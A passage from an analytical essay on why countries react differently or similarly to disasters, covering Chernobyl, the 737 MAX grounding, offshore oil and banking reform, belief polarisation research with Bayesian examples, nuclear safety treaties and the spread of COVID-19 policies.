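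Koopmans and Duyvendak instead point to political opportunities. German campaigners were already fighting a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats opposed the plant, and some politicians in the governing parties had doubts about nuclear power. In France, every major party supported nuclear power. The Dutch government faced an election within weeks and quickly postponed a decision on new reactors, which left campaigners with nothing to oppose. The Swiss government also postponed a disputed plant at Kaiseraugst in October.

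German federalism added to the alarm. In *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl*, a Clean Energy Wire interview, the historian Karena Kalmbach says that Western European reactions were quite similar in the first days after Chernobyl. The West German government, like the French, insisted that there was no acute danger to health. But German states and towns could contradict it, and several banned fresh vegetables or closed playgrounds. Germans in Kehl left their lettuces in the ground, while lettuce was officially considered harmless across the Rhine in Strasbourg.

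Dividing power among many bodies can therefore give opponents of a new law more places to block it and worried officials more places to raise the alarm. A federal country may have a louder debate than a centralised one and still take longer to legislate.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also make the bolder claim that people turned against nuclear power where the movement against it had succeeded and came to accept it where resistance seemed hopeless. They compared opinion polls with how much of its 1974 nuclear power plans each country had carried out.

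| Country | Opponents' lead over supporters, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity in 1988, as a percentage of the share planned in 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132 |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103 |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84 |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 72 |
| Britain | −32 | 1 | 44 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11 |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0 |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0 |

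(The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

The pattern is clear, but it doesn't establish the direction of cause. Denmark fits the claim, since its parliament had dropped nuclear power from its plans in 1985, before Chernobyl. Italy fits less well. Its voters rejected nuclear power in November 1987 and the government closed the last plants afterwards, so hostile opinion probably helped cause the closures. Each country also has only two polls, one before Chernobyl and one after, so the figures can't separate the effect of the accident from that of the movement.

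### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed soon after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had set off flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the second crash, regulators around the world had to decide at the same time, with much the same information, whether to ground the aircraft.

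| Authority | Grounded the aircraft | Reason given | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | Two new aircraft of one type had crashed in similar circumstances, and China had "zero tolerance" for safety hazards | December 2021, with passenger flights from January 2023 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | Nobody could rule out a common cause | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | Wreckage and satellite data now linked the crashes | November 2020 |

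Other regulators normally followed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on American aircraft, but this time the FAA held out against grounding the aircraft. On 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March because satellite data showed similarities between the two flights, and the United States followed within hours.

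Caution explains the early groundings better than rivalry with Boeing or the United States. A regulator that did not know the cause of the crashes could ground the aircraft until it found out, as China and Europe chose to do, or let it fly until evidence connected the crashes, as the FAA did. China was in a trade war with the United States and was developing its own competitor to the 737, and Europe is the home of Airbus, Boeing's main rival. But Singapore and Australia, which don't make large airliners, also acted before the FAA. Grounding the aircraft was also expensive for China, whose airlines owned nearly 100 of the fewer than 400 in service.

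Boeing's importance probably contributed to the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX, although the agency said it was following the data. Boeing was one of the largest American exporters, its chief executive had called President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the aircraft, and the FAA had delegated much of its certification work on the plane to Boeing employees. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts had estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

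The FAA does sometimes ground American aircraft quickly. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody. But only about 50 of the planes were in service worldwide, six of them with an American airline, so grounding them cost much less. The burnt batteries also left little doubt about what had failed.

The four months after the Lion Air crash matter more than the two-day gap between the Chinese and American groundings of the 737 MAX in March 2019. During those months, China and Europe let the aircraft fly, as the United States did, because they relied on the FAA's judgement. The second crash damaged their trust in both the FAA and the aircraft.

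Rivalry is a more plausible explanation for when countries let the aircraft return. Europe's regulator did its own review and cleared the aircraft only ten weeks after the FAA, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to protect Airbus. Brazil, which also has an aircraft industry, had cleared it within days of the FAA. China took a further year to approve the changes, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft until 13 months after that. China had said from the start that it wanted approved design changes, retrained pilots and clear findings about both crashes. Those conditions could justify some delay, and the pandemic had reduced Chinese air travel, but poor relations with the United States probably lengthened the wait.

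### When the industry matters to the whole economy

A country's dependence on an industry may lead it to protect that industry after a disaster, but it can also lead to strict rules. Britain relied heavily on North Sea oil when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended moving responsibility for safety out of the energy ministry, which also promoted production. The government accepted all his recommendations, and operators then had to show a separate safety agency how they would control the risks on each platform.

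The United States responded more weakly to the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout of 2010, which killed 11 workers and spilled nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department split up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety, but Congress passed no broad new law on drilling safety. Carrigan warns in *Reform in Real Time* that disasters create intense pressure for forceful action even when the available solutions don't fit the problem. A reorganisation made under that pressure can look dramatic but be merely symbolic.

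Carrigan's study is a chapter of *Policy Shock* (2017), which contains ten case studies of how industrial democracies responded to crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to new institutions and tighter standards. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), by Balleisen, one of the book's editors, lists factors that seemed to separate significant reform from cosmetic reform. They included how far a government had already committed itself to reforms that others had blocked, how severe the harm was, whether there were obvious villains and victims, and whether similar crises had followed one another. Balleisen classed *Deepwater Horizon* as a possible case of limited or cosmetic change.

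How regulators work also affects what counts as a reaction. Ole Andreas Engen, who studies Norwegian oil safety, contrasts American and Norwegian regulation in Havtil's *Balancing trust and authority*. American regulators work from detailed rules, make unannounced inspections, fine companies and take them to court. Norway relies more on trust and general safety goals. The Norwegian government's *Follow-up of the HSE regime* reports that experts who reviewed the Norwegian system in 2012–13 found that it mostly worked well, but asked for clearer requirements on the risk of major accidents. A regulator that keeps adjusting its methods may have little to overhaul after a disaster, and a researcher who counts new laws could mistake the lack of them for neglect.

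Banking also counts against the idea that important industries escape reform. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain, which has a very large financial sector, ordered its biggest banks to separate ordinary deposits from investment banking. France and Germany passed milder laws that affected only a small part of their banks' business. E-International Relations' *Politics of Banking in Europe* attributes the three countries' different priorities to how much institutional power critics of "too big to fail" banks had in each country. Another likely reason is that huge banks would be very expensive for a country to rescue again.

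An industry's economic importance seems to affect the kind of reform a government adopts more than the amount. Governments that depend on an industry rarely try to close it, but they may accept expensive reforms that allow it to continue. The United States took this approach with Boeing in December 2020, when Congress tightened the rules on aircraft certification.

Balleisen notes that reform of this kind often takes a decade or more, because both the causes and the remedies are complicated. His examples are the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, and Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital. Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, but regulators spent years writing the rules to implement it. A comparison made two years after the crisis would have missed much of the result.

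### Information and one-party states

Institutions also affect how many disasters a country has. E. J. Fagan's *Political institutions, punctuated equilibrium theory, and policy disasters* studies financial crises and natural and technological disasters in 70 countries over 60 years. Fagan defines a policy disaster as an extremely bad result that a government did not intend and could have avoided. An earlier version (2021) distinguishes disasters caused by negligence from those caused by mistaken policies.

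Fagan argues that errors accumulate when a government doesn't hear about a problem or can't agree to correct it. He found that disasters are more likely in countries where more actors can block a change and in countries where information flows less freely. He expected the flow of information to have the stronger effect. Closed governments may hide some of their failures, so the data may understate the danger of poor information.

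Calomiris and Jaremski (2026), in *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*, argue that financial crises reflect the political structures and blind spots of the societies in which they occur. If so, two countries' reactions to banking crises are harder to compare, because the countries did not suffer the same external shock and the institutions that helped cause each crisis will also influence the response.

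One-party states have few formal veto points, but information flows poorly in them. Their leaders can act within hours, as China did with the 737 MAX, because no court or opposition party can stop them. They can also decide whether the public hears of a disaster, so what would be a focusing event elsewhere may never become one. Koopmans and Duyvendak think that an accident like Chernobyl would probably have drawn little public reaction before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, because the Soviet authorities would have kept quiet and evacuated fewer people. Even under Gorbachev, the Soviet press reported the accident only after the Western press had. The Soviet authorities had kept a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals an official secret for three decades.

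Control of information may also make policy more erratic. Shafi and Mallinson, in *Evaluating punctuated equilibrium dynamics within a crisis context*, summarise earlier research finding that autocracies change policy more abruptly than democracies because their leaders are less well informed. Officials who fear blame don't report small failures, so leaders make fewer small corrections and more large ones.

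After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, China's government responded with both concealment and rapid policy changes. Workers buried part of the wreckage, and propaganda officials told newspapers to limit their coverage, but passengers and bystanders had already spread the news on social media. Within weeks the government cut train speeds and suspended approval of new lines. In 2013 it abolished the railway ministry.

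Acting on the 737 MAX crashes was easier for the Chinese leadership than acting on a serious failure in a Chinese industry at home would be. The crashes happened abroad, so Chinese leaders could not have hidden them, and the manufacturer was American. With a domestic failure, they would have more to lose from publicity and a better chance of preventing it. Outsiders mainly see the disasters that become public, so they are likely to overestimate how readily such governments act on those that don't.

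## How can the same accident teach opposite lessons?

An accident that stops short of catastrophe shows that something failed and that something kept the failure from getting worse, so people can agree on every detail and still disagree about what it proves. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same accounts of breakdowns that had ended without catastrophe. Supporters concluded that the safeguards had worked, and opponents concluded that luck had prevented something worse. Each side became more confident in its original view.

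Americans had already divided this way over Three Mile Island. According to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, this may be one reason the accident had only a mild longer-term effect on opinion. Both sides had evidence for their view. The containment building held, but operators had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, and water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours before a newly arrived supervisor thought to close a valve.

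Plous built on a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They chose 48 Stanford students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. The students read two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and the other that they did not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done and more convincing. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters then said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

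After reading only a short summary of a study's result, students on both sides reported moving in the direction of that result. They moved apart only after reading about the methods, the criticisms and the researchers' replies. If people react to accidents in the same way, the first news may push almost everyone in one direction, and the long argument over causes may then separate them.

### How supporters kept their views after Chernobyl and Fukushima

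Real accidents are harder to study than written summaries, because researchers rarely know what people thought beforehand. In 1989 the psychologist Richard Eiser and his colleagues published a study of people living near a British nuclear power station. According to *Reconciling nuclear risk* (Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, 2015), opinion moved slightly against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and people who viewed it more favourably were less likely to regard the accident as a catastrophe.

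Eiser, Hannover and colleagues (1990), in *Nuclear Attitudes after Chernobyl*, surveyed 840 people at universities in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands, and found that their reactions to Chernobyl closely matched their attitudes to other nuclear issues in their own countries. The survey took place only after the accident, so Chernobyl may have changed some respondents' attitudes.

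Eiser's group adapted a scheme by the psychologist Robert Abelson to describe four ways supporters defended their position. Supporters could dismiss the accident as a freak event (denial), argue that it had little relevance to Britain (differentiation), emphasise the benefits of nuclear power (bolstering), or say that the industry would become safer by learning from it (transcendence). The argument that Western reactors were designed differently from Chernobyl's is an example of differentiation.

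After Fukushima, Jones and colleagues looked for these defences among 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield. They asked each person to design an electricity supply for Britain from coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports, with no more than half from any one source. On average, supporters of nuclear power chose a mix with 36.5 per cent nuclear, and everyone else chose about 10 per cent. Supporters said the accident had made them choose slightly less nuclear power than they otherwise would have.

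Bolstering seems to have been the supporters' main defence. Among people with the same general attitude to nuclear power, those who thought Britain needed it chose more of it, but people's opinions of the risk of another disaster made no clear difference to their choice. A person can therefore conclude that reactors are more dangerous than they had thought and, if the alternatives look worse, still want to build them. The average choice was also close to that of a national sample from a year before the accident, although the participants were university volunteers and not a good match for that sample.

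*The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* covers 286 people whom researchers questioned five times between December 1986 and October 1988. Supporters of nuclear power had less stable attitudes than opponents and were more ambivalent about its risks and benefits. Individuals also changed their minds much more than the averages suggested, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

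Some people paid more attention after Chernobyl without changing what they believed. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* compares answers that 69 residents of south-western Washington State gave five months before the accident and one month after it. The residents thought and talked about a nearby nuclear plant more often after Chernobyl, but on average they did not consider an accident there significantly more likely.

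### Most people move the same way

In Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, every student read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and the students themselves judged how much their opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, avoided both weaknesses in three experiments by randomly assigning people to different information and measuring their opinions afterwards.

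For the experiment on the death penalty, Guess and Coppock updated the 1979 materials and recruited nearly 700 people with clear views. Some read two studies in which executions reduced crime, some read two in which executions increased it, and others read various mixtures. Among both supporters and opponents, belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale for those who read the two favourable studies than for those who read the two unfavourable ones. But when asked how their views had changed, supporters and opponents who had read one study from each side reported moving apart, as they had in 1979. Even when people's views have shifted with the evidence, they apparently feel that those views have hardened.

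In another experiment, 2,122 Americans took a survey about gun control in June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Evidence that gun laws don't work reduced support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them. Evidence that gun laws do work barely changed anyone's view, perhaps because the national argument was so intense that people had already heard that evidence.

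In the remaining experiment, about 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, but only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that a few people may still have reacted against the evidence, and that this may happen more often in a bitter political dispute.

These results are compatible with those of Plous. Most of the studies and videos that Guess and Coppock used clearly supported one side, so people only had to decide how much weight to give them. An accident that does no great harm doesn't clearly support either side, so people must also decide which side it supports. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that people routinely become more extreme because they have been shown to be wrong.

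Even when two groups move in the same direction, the gap between them may change. Two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage raised the wage that supporters wanted by $1.40 and the wage that opponents wanted by $0.60, so the groups ended further apart. On a seven-point scale, the same videos raised approval by 0.77 points among opponents and only 0.35 among supporters, so the groups ended closer together. Supporters were already near the top of that scale and had little room to move. Chance could explain either difference, but the two results show that whether a gap grows or shrinks can depend on how researchers measure it.

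### The arithmetic of belief revision

Probabilities have the same problem, because someone who is already 95 per cent sure can't rise by another ten points. Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in response to evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 30 per cent corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

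The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is serious than if it is not. Suppose a certain kind of accident has a 40 per cent chance of happening within ten years if a technology is seriously dangerous, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. The ratio is 4, so the accident multiplies the odds of serious danger by 4. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 reduces them.

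Suppose that before an accident, country A puts the chance of a serious danger at 30 per cent and country B puts it at 5 per cent. The table gives their estimates afterwards.

| Likelihood ratio | Country A | Country B | Gap in points | A's odds divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 30% | 5% | 25 | 8.1 |
| 4 for both | 63% | 17% | 46 | 8.1 |
| 100 for both | 98% | 84% | 14 | 8.1 |
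| 4 for A, 0.8 for B | 63% | 4% | 59 | 40.7 |

If both countries accept a ratio of 4, both become more worried, but the gap between them almost doubles, even though they agree about what the accident means. If the ratio is 100, the evidence is so strong that both become nearly certain, and the gap shrinks.

The last column is the same whenever the countries share a ratio, because the accident multiplies both countries' odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the accident adds the same amount to each country's log-odds and leaves the distance between them unchanged. In this example, the distance is 2.1, the natural logarithm of 8.1, both before and after the accident. On this scale, two countries move closer together or further apart only if they use different ratios.

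But governments and voters think in probabilities, and the gap between these two countries' probabilities narrows only if the shared ratio is above about 44, which is 1 divided by the product of their starting odds. A worrying accident with a smaller ratio widens the gap.

Several accidents can narrow a gap that a single accident widens. If three unrelated accidents each have a ratio of 4, the gap goes from 25 points to 46 after the first, 42 after the second, and 19 after the third. The accidents must be unrelated, because if the same faulty valve caused all three, the later two would add little evidence to the first.

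In the last row of the table, country B becomes slightly less worried after the accident. This can happen even if both countries find the breakdown alarming. Suppose both think a breakdown is four times as likely if the danger is serious. Country A thinks luck contained it, and luck is equally likely either way, so A multiplies by 1 and keeps a ratio of 4. Country B thinks the operators contained it, and that they would be only a fifth as likely to do so if the danger were serious, so B multiplies 4 by 0.2 and gets 0.8. The countries disagree only about why the breakdown went no further, as did the people Plous studied. Finding out why could change the countries' beliefs more than further details about the breakdown would.

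### Can both sides be reasoning well?

Psychologists have often treated opposite reactions to the same evidence as proof that someone is irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when that is true. They considered two people who agree on how the possible causes and the evidence are connected and differ only in their initial beliefs. If only the danger itself affects the chance of an accident, both people must use the same likelihood ratio, so both must become more worried or both less.

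The result changes if something else also affects the evidence. In one example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A blood test then shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more certain of their own diagnosis. This is reasonable if high cholesterol suggests disease 1 in patients with low blood sugar and disease 2 in patients with high blood sugar, and the doctor who favors disease 1 expects the patient's blood sugar to be low while the other expects it to be high.

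Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose high cholesterol has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in the two combinations that favour it and a 20 per cent chance in the other two. One doctor thinks disease 1 is 60 per cent likely and is 90 per cent sure that the patient has low blood sugar. For this doctor, the chance of high cholesterol is 74 per cent under disease 1 and 26 per cent under disease 2, a ratio of about 2.8, so seeing it raises belief in disease 1 to 81 per cent. A colleague who starts at 40 per cent and is 90 per cent sure of high blood sugar falls to 19 per cent after the same result. Neither has made a mistake, and a blood sugar test would settle most of their disagreement.

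Jern and colleagues suggest that the students in the 1979 experiment may have been reasonable too. A supporter of the death penalty might have thought that most researchers opposed it and that researchers tend to find what they expect. That student would then learn little from a study against the death penalty, but would find a study in its favour surprising and therefore persuasive. An opponent who thought most researchers favoured executions would reason the other way. Similarly, a warning about reactors may be more convincing from the nuclear industry than from Greenpeace. Nobody recorded what the students assumed about researchers, so this explanation shows only that they could have been rational.

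People's views can also diverge when there are more than two possibilities. Dixit and Weibull (2007), in *Political polarization*, observe that when a government policy fails, some citizens want to reverse it and others want more of it. They show that both reactions can be consistent with Bayes' rule. A week after the Sandy Hook shooting, for example, the National Rifle Association called for armed guards in every American school, while President Obama was preparing to ask Congress for stricter gun laws.

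Suppose, as a simplified case, that there is a blackout in a partly deregulated electricity market. Everyone agrees that a blackout has a 40 per cent chance if deregulation went too far, a 40 per cent chance if it did not go far enough, and a 10 per cent chance if it was about right. A critic of deregulation starts out 50 per cent sure that it went too far, 40 per cent sure that it was about right, and 10 per cent sure that it did not go far enough. After the blackout, the critic is 71 per cent sure that it went too far and gives the other two views 14 per cent each. An enthusiast who starts with the first and last figures swapped ends up 71 per cent sure that deregulation did not go far enough. Both used the same likelihoods, but the blackout cut their confidence in the middle position from 40 to 14 per cent, and most of that confidence moved to the view each already favoured.

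These models could be used to justify almost any reaction. Guess and Coppock note that Bayes' rule is compatible with a wide range of behaviour, including backlash, because it does not specify which ratio a person should use. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, identifies one limit, which is that people who follow the rule can't predict which way their own beliefs will move on average. If they could, they should already have changed their minds. Dorst argues that real polarisation is often predictable in this way, and that the usual rational explanations fail to account for it.

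If a contained accident lowers officials' estimate of the danger, some other outcome, such as an accident that safeguards failed to contain, would have to raise it. Officials who can say beforehand what would worry them may be weighing the evidence, but those who would take every possible outcome as confirmation of their policy are not.

### Does a state have beliefs?

Country A and country B each had a single belief, but people within real countries disagree. The American political scientist Peter Katzenstein nevertheless argued in 2003 that countries can understand the same event in characteristically different ways. He compared German and Japanese reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government declared a war on terrorism, whereas Germans tended to treat the attacks as a crime and the Japanese treated them as a crisis to manage. Katzenstein attributed these differences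 to each country's institutions and to how it saw itself in relation to others.

On this account, a country's habits and institutions outlast any particular minister. But such habits are hard to separate from more immediate circumstances. Three of the hijacker pilots had lived in Hamburg, so Germany, unlike Japan, had suspects to trace. Police work was an obvious response whatever Germans thought about terrorism in general.

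In West Germany, support for the country's nuclear programme fell from 52 per cent in 1982 to 29 per cent shortly after Chernobyl, according to Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl*. In Britain, support for expanding nuclear power fell from 34 to 18 per cent between March and May 1986. Renn expected such changes to last only where the fallout had been serious or where many people had been undecided before the accident. Greece received less fallout than central Europe, but many Greeks had no settled opinion, and attitudes there changed dramatically.

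Renn compares a settled opinion to an inoculation. People who have publicly defended nuclear power can hear bad news about it without changing their minds, while an undecided person may use an accident as a reason to take sides. In Bayes' rule, this means committed supporters use a likelihood ratio closer to 1. They could be stubborn, but they could also be reasoning well, because someone who has thought carefully about reactors may already have allowed for an occasional accident.

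Even the same person can seem calm or alarmed about an accident, depending on whether they are asked about personal danger or policy. In a German survey that Renn describes, only 15 per cent of people were convinced that Chernobyl's fallout would harm their own health, but more than 70 per cent wanted to ban nuclear energy or at least freeze it.

Germans also disagreed about whom to trust. Almost a third trusted both pro-nuclear and anti-nuclear sources, a quarter trusted only anti-nuclear ones, a fifth only pro-nuclear ones, and 15 per cent neither. When the government said there was no danger, these groups had good reason to draw different conclusions. People in the same country can therefore use different likelihood ratios because they trust different sources, just as the two doctors did because they made different assumptions about blood sugar.

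Experts and the public may disagree for years. Cohen and Lichter write in *Nuclear Power* that most American scientific experts continued to support nuclear power after Three Mile Island, while much of the public opposed it. They argue that decisions had meanwhile passed from professionals to activists, concerned citizens and the media. If so, American policy could have changed even if no expert or voter changed their mind, because different people's beliefs now shaped it.

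Officials and experts can also disagree without either being wrong. *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement* describes two policy advisers who see the same two streams of evidence but weight them differently because they disagree about how relevant each is to the decision. Germany's two commissions after Fukushima are a plausible example, since one judged the safety of the plants and the other whether the risk was worth taking.

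When groups within a country disagree about a danger, the belief that matters is the one held by whoever can decide. In a referendum like Italy's that is the voters, and in a technical review like Britain's it is the regulator. Averaging the groups' beliefs isn't useful. If regulators put a danger at 5 per cent, scientists at 10 per cent and the public at 60 per cent, the average is 25 per cent, which none of them believes. It is therefore risky to say what "China" or "the United States" concluded from an AI incident without saying who in each country drew that conclusion and whether they could act on it.

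Decision-makers also have to consider the cost of acting. Suppose countries A and B both think a safety law is worth passing if the chance of serious danger is above 15 per cent. Before the accident, A puts the chance at 30 per cent and has the law, while B puts it at 5 per cent and does not. If both then accept a ratio of 4, A's estimate rises to 63 per cent and B's to 17 per cent, so B passes the law too. Their policies now match, although their estimates are further apart than before. If the law were a little more expensive and worth passing only above 20 per cent, the accident would not have changed B's policy.

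## When do countries end up doing the same thing after a disaster?

Countries adopt matching policies after a disaster when they reach an agreement through an organization they already belong to, when they copy each other, or when their regulators work from a shared technical standard. This can happen even if they disagree about the technology that failed. Germany and France made opposite choices about nuclear power after Fukushima but tested their reactors in the same way.

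### Treaties after Chernobyl, a voluntary plan after Fukushima

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is linked to the United Nations, adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification requires a government to warn other countries if an accident may send radioactive material across their borders. The government must tell them when and where the accident happened and, as far as it can, what caused it and how the release is likely to spread. The other treaty sets out how countries ask for and provide emergency help.

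Experts from 62 countries drafted both texts within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. They could draw on earlier work, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA describe in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In the 1960s, governments had given up on a draft treaty on emergency assistance. After Three Mile Island, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands proposed a new one, but the IAEA expected long negotiations, so it issued voluntary guidelines first, in 1984 and 1985. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to turn the guidelines into law.

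The treaties left out the most contentious matters. Governments may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which India's representative complained about at the signing. The IAEA's members also put off deciding whether a state should pay for damage it causes abroad. Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, considers the treaties a real achievement but thinks they show how determined governments were to keep control of nuclear matters. Neither treaty set a standard for reactors. Governments did not adopt one until the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

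Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents. In June 2011 the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, told ministers that "business as usual" was impossible. He wanted compulsory peer reviews, in which foreign experts inspect a country's plants, and inspections of a tenth of the world's plants within three years. Governments removed both proposals from the action plan, mainly under American pressure, according to diplomats quoted in Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*. An early draft committed countries to invite reviews periodically. In a later draft, countries were only "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them, Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reports.

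Governments that disagreed about nuclear power itself could still agree about inspections. France wanted to keep its reactors and Germany was closing its own, but both wanted compulsory international inspections. Dahl, reporting for Reuters, listed Germany, France and Switzerland among the countries disappointed by the IAEA's safety plan, and the United States, India, China and Pakistan among those that had resisted compulsory inspections. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, still called for compulsory inspections at the United Nations in September 2011, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*.

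In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make part of this binding. The amendment would have required designers of new plants to aim to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years, and owners of existing plants to apply the same aim when improving them. The convention's members met in February 2015, could not agree on the amendment, and adopted a political statement, the Vienna Declaration, instead. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the declaration keeps the aim but calls for improvements to existing plants only where they are "reasonably practicable".

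Diplomats told Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, that the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. Opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify it and that tougher rules might put countries off peer review altogether. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought many governments also feared the cost of refitting old plants. Yet he called the declaration "a success for nuclear safety worldwide", according to ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*.

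### Why the responses differed

Chernobyl contaminated land from Scandinavia to Germany, which meant many governments had suffered from the lack of a warning. Fukushima did little harm outside Japan. By 2011, countries also already had rules on warnings and emergency help, so only harder issues were left to negotiate.

The most important difference was probably what governments had to give up. Warning a neighbour costs little and leaves a government in charge of its own reactors, whereas compulsory inspections and refits are expensive and let outsiders judge whether a plant is safe. The contrast between the accidents shrinks if we compare only binding rules on reactor safety. These took eight years after Chernobyl, and an attempt to strengthen them failed four years after Fukushima. Amano himself had stopped trying to get binding international standards, which he calls "elusive" in the World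 Energy Council's *Prospects low for international nuclear safety standards*. He says there that he would rather carry out plans that countries had agreed on.

The European Union did pass a binding rule in July 2014, seven months before the Swiss amendment failed. Its revised nuclear safety law included a very similar aim for new plants and called for reasonably practicable improvements to old ones. Unlike the treaty's 77 countries as a whole, EU members had already accepted a common court and way of making laws, so one more safety rule took little additional power from them.

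### Copying in March 2020

Governments can also end up with the same policy without negotiating. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a clear recent example. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 80 per cent of them adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, even though they differed in their hospitals, the age of their populations and how far the virus had spread.

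The researchers tested what predicted how quickly a country, after its first reported case, adopted nationwide measures such as closing schools and workplaces, banning public events or restricting movement. A government's rate of adopting a measure rose by 32 per cent for each country in its region that had already adopted it, so three earlier adopters would make the rate about 2.3 times as high (1.32³). A country's own death rate was a poor predictor. Densely populated countries acted faster, and countries with more hospital beds acted more slowly.

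More democratic countries were slower to act but followed their neighbours more closely. The estimates imply that each additional earlier adopter raised the adoption rate by roughly a fifth in a country scoring 74 out of 100 for democracy, and by roughly half in one scoring 92. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that governments copy each other when they can't tell what will work, partly because none wants to look slow. The same fear may have affected aviation regulators in 2019, when they grounded the 737 MAX within days of each other.

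Some of this may have causes other than copying. The number of earlier adopters can only rise with time, so anything that alarmed every government in mid-March, such as the scenes in Italian hospitals, would also make them look as if they were following each other. Sebhatu and colleagues allowed for the World Health Organization's announcement of a pandemic on 11 March and still found the same result. They also found that adoptions in the same region predicted a country's behaviour better than adoptions across the whole OECD, as copying would produce. But neighbours tend to have outbreaks at about the same time, so this evidence is not conclusive.

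Governments may also have been following similar plans. *The value conflict between freedom and security* notes that many national pandemic plans already included school closures, so two countries could close their schools in the same week without either copying the other. Those plans did not include closing borders, so border closures are better evidence of copying. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* reports that restrictions were more likely in countries that were richer, more densely populated or reached later by the virus. The finding about later arrival is also consistent with copying, since those countries had more time to watch others.

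Worldwide data suggest that governments were not simply responding to their own outbreaks when they closed schools. Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *The global viralization of policies*, recorded the date of the first reported case in 172 countries and the date on which 165 countries closed their schools. The closures were closer together in time than the first cases, with a standard deviation of 7 days compared with 18. Fourteen countries closed their schools before reporting any cases. Countries with closer ties to the rest of the world acted faster, while those better prepared for epidemics acted more slowly, perhaps because they had other options.

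The similarity was limited and did not last. Of the 50 countries covered in *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures*, 47 closed their primary schools but only half imposed a national lockdown. Even the Nordic countries, which have a lot in common, differed. According to *Epidemiological outcomes and policy implementation in the Nordic countries*, Iceland restricted public transport for less than 90 days, while Sweden kept its mildest level of restriction for more than 450.

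### Stress tests and bank capital

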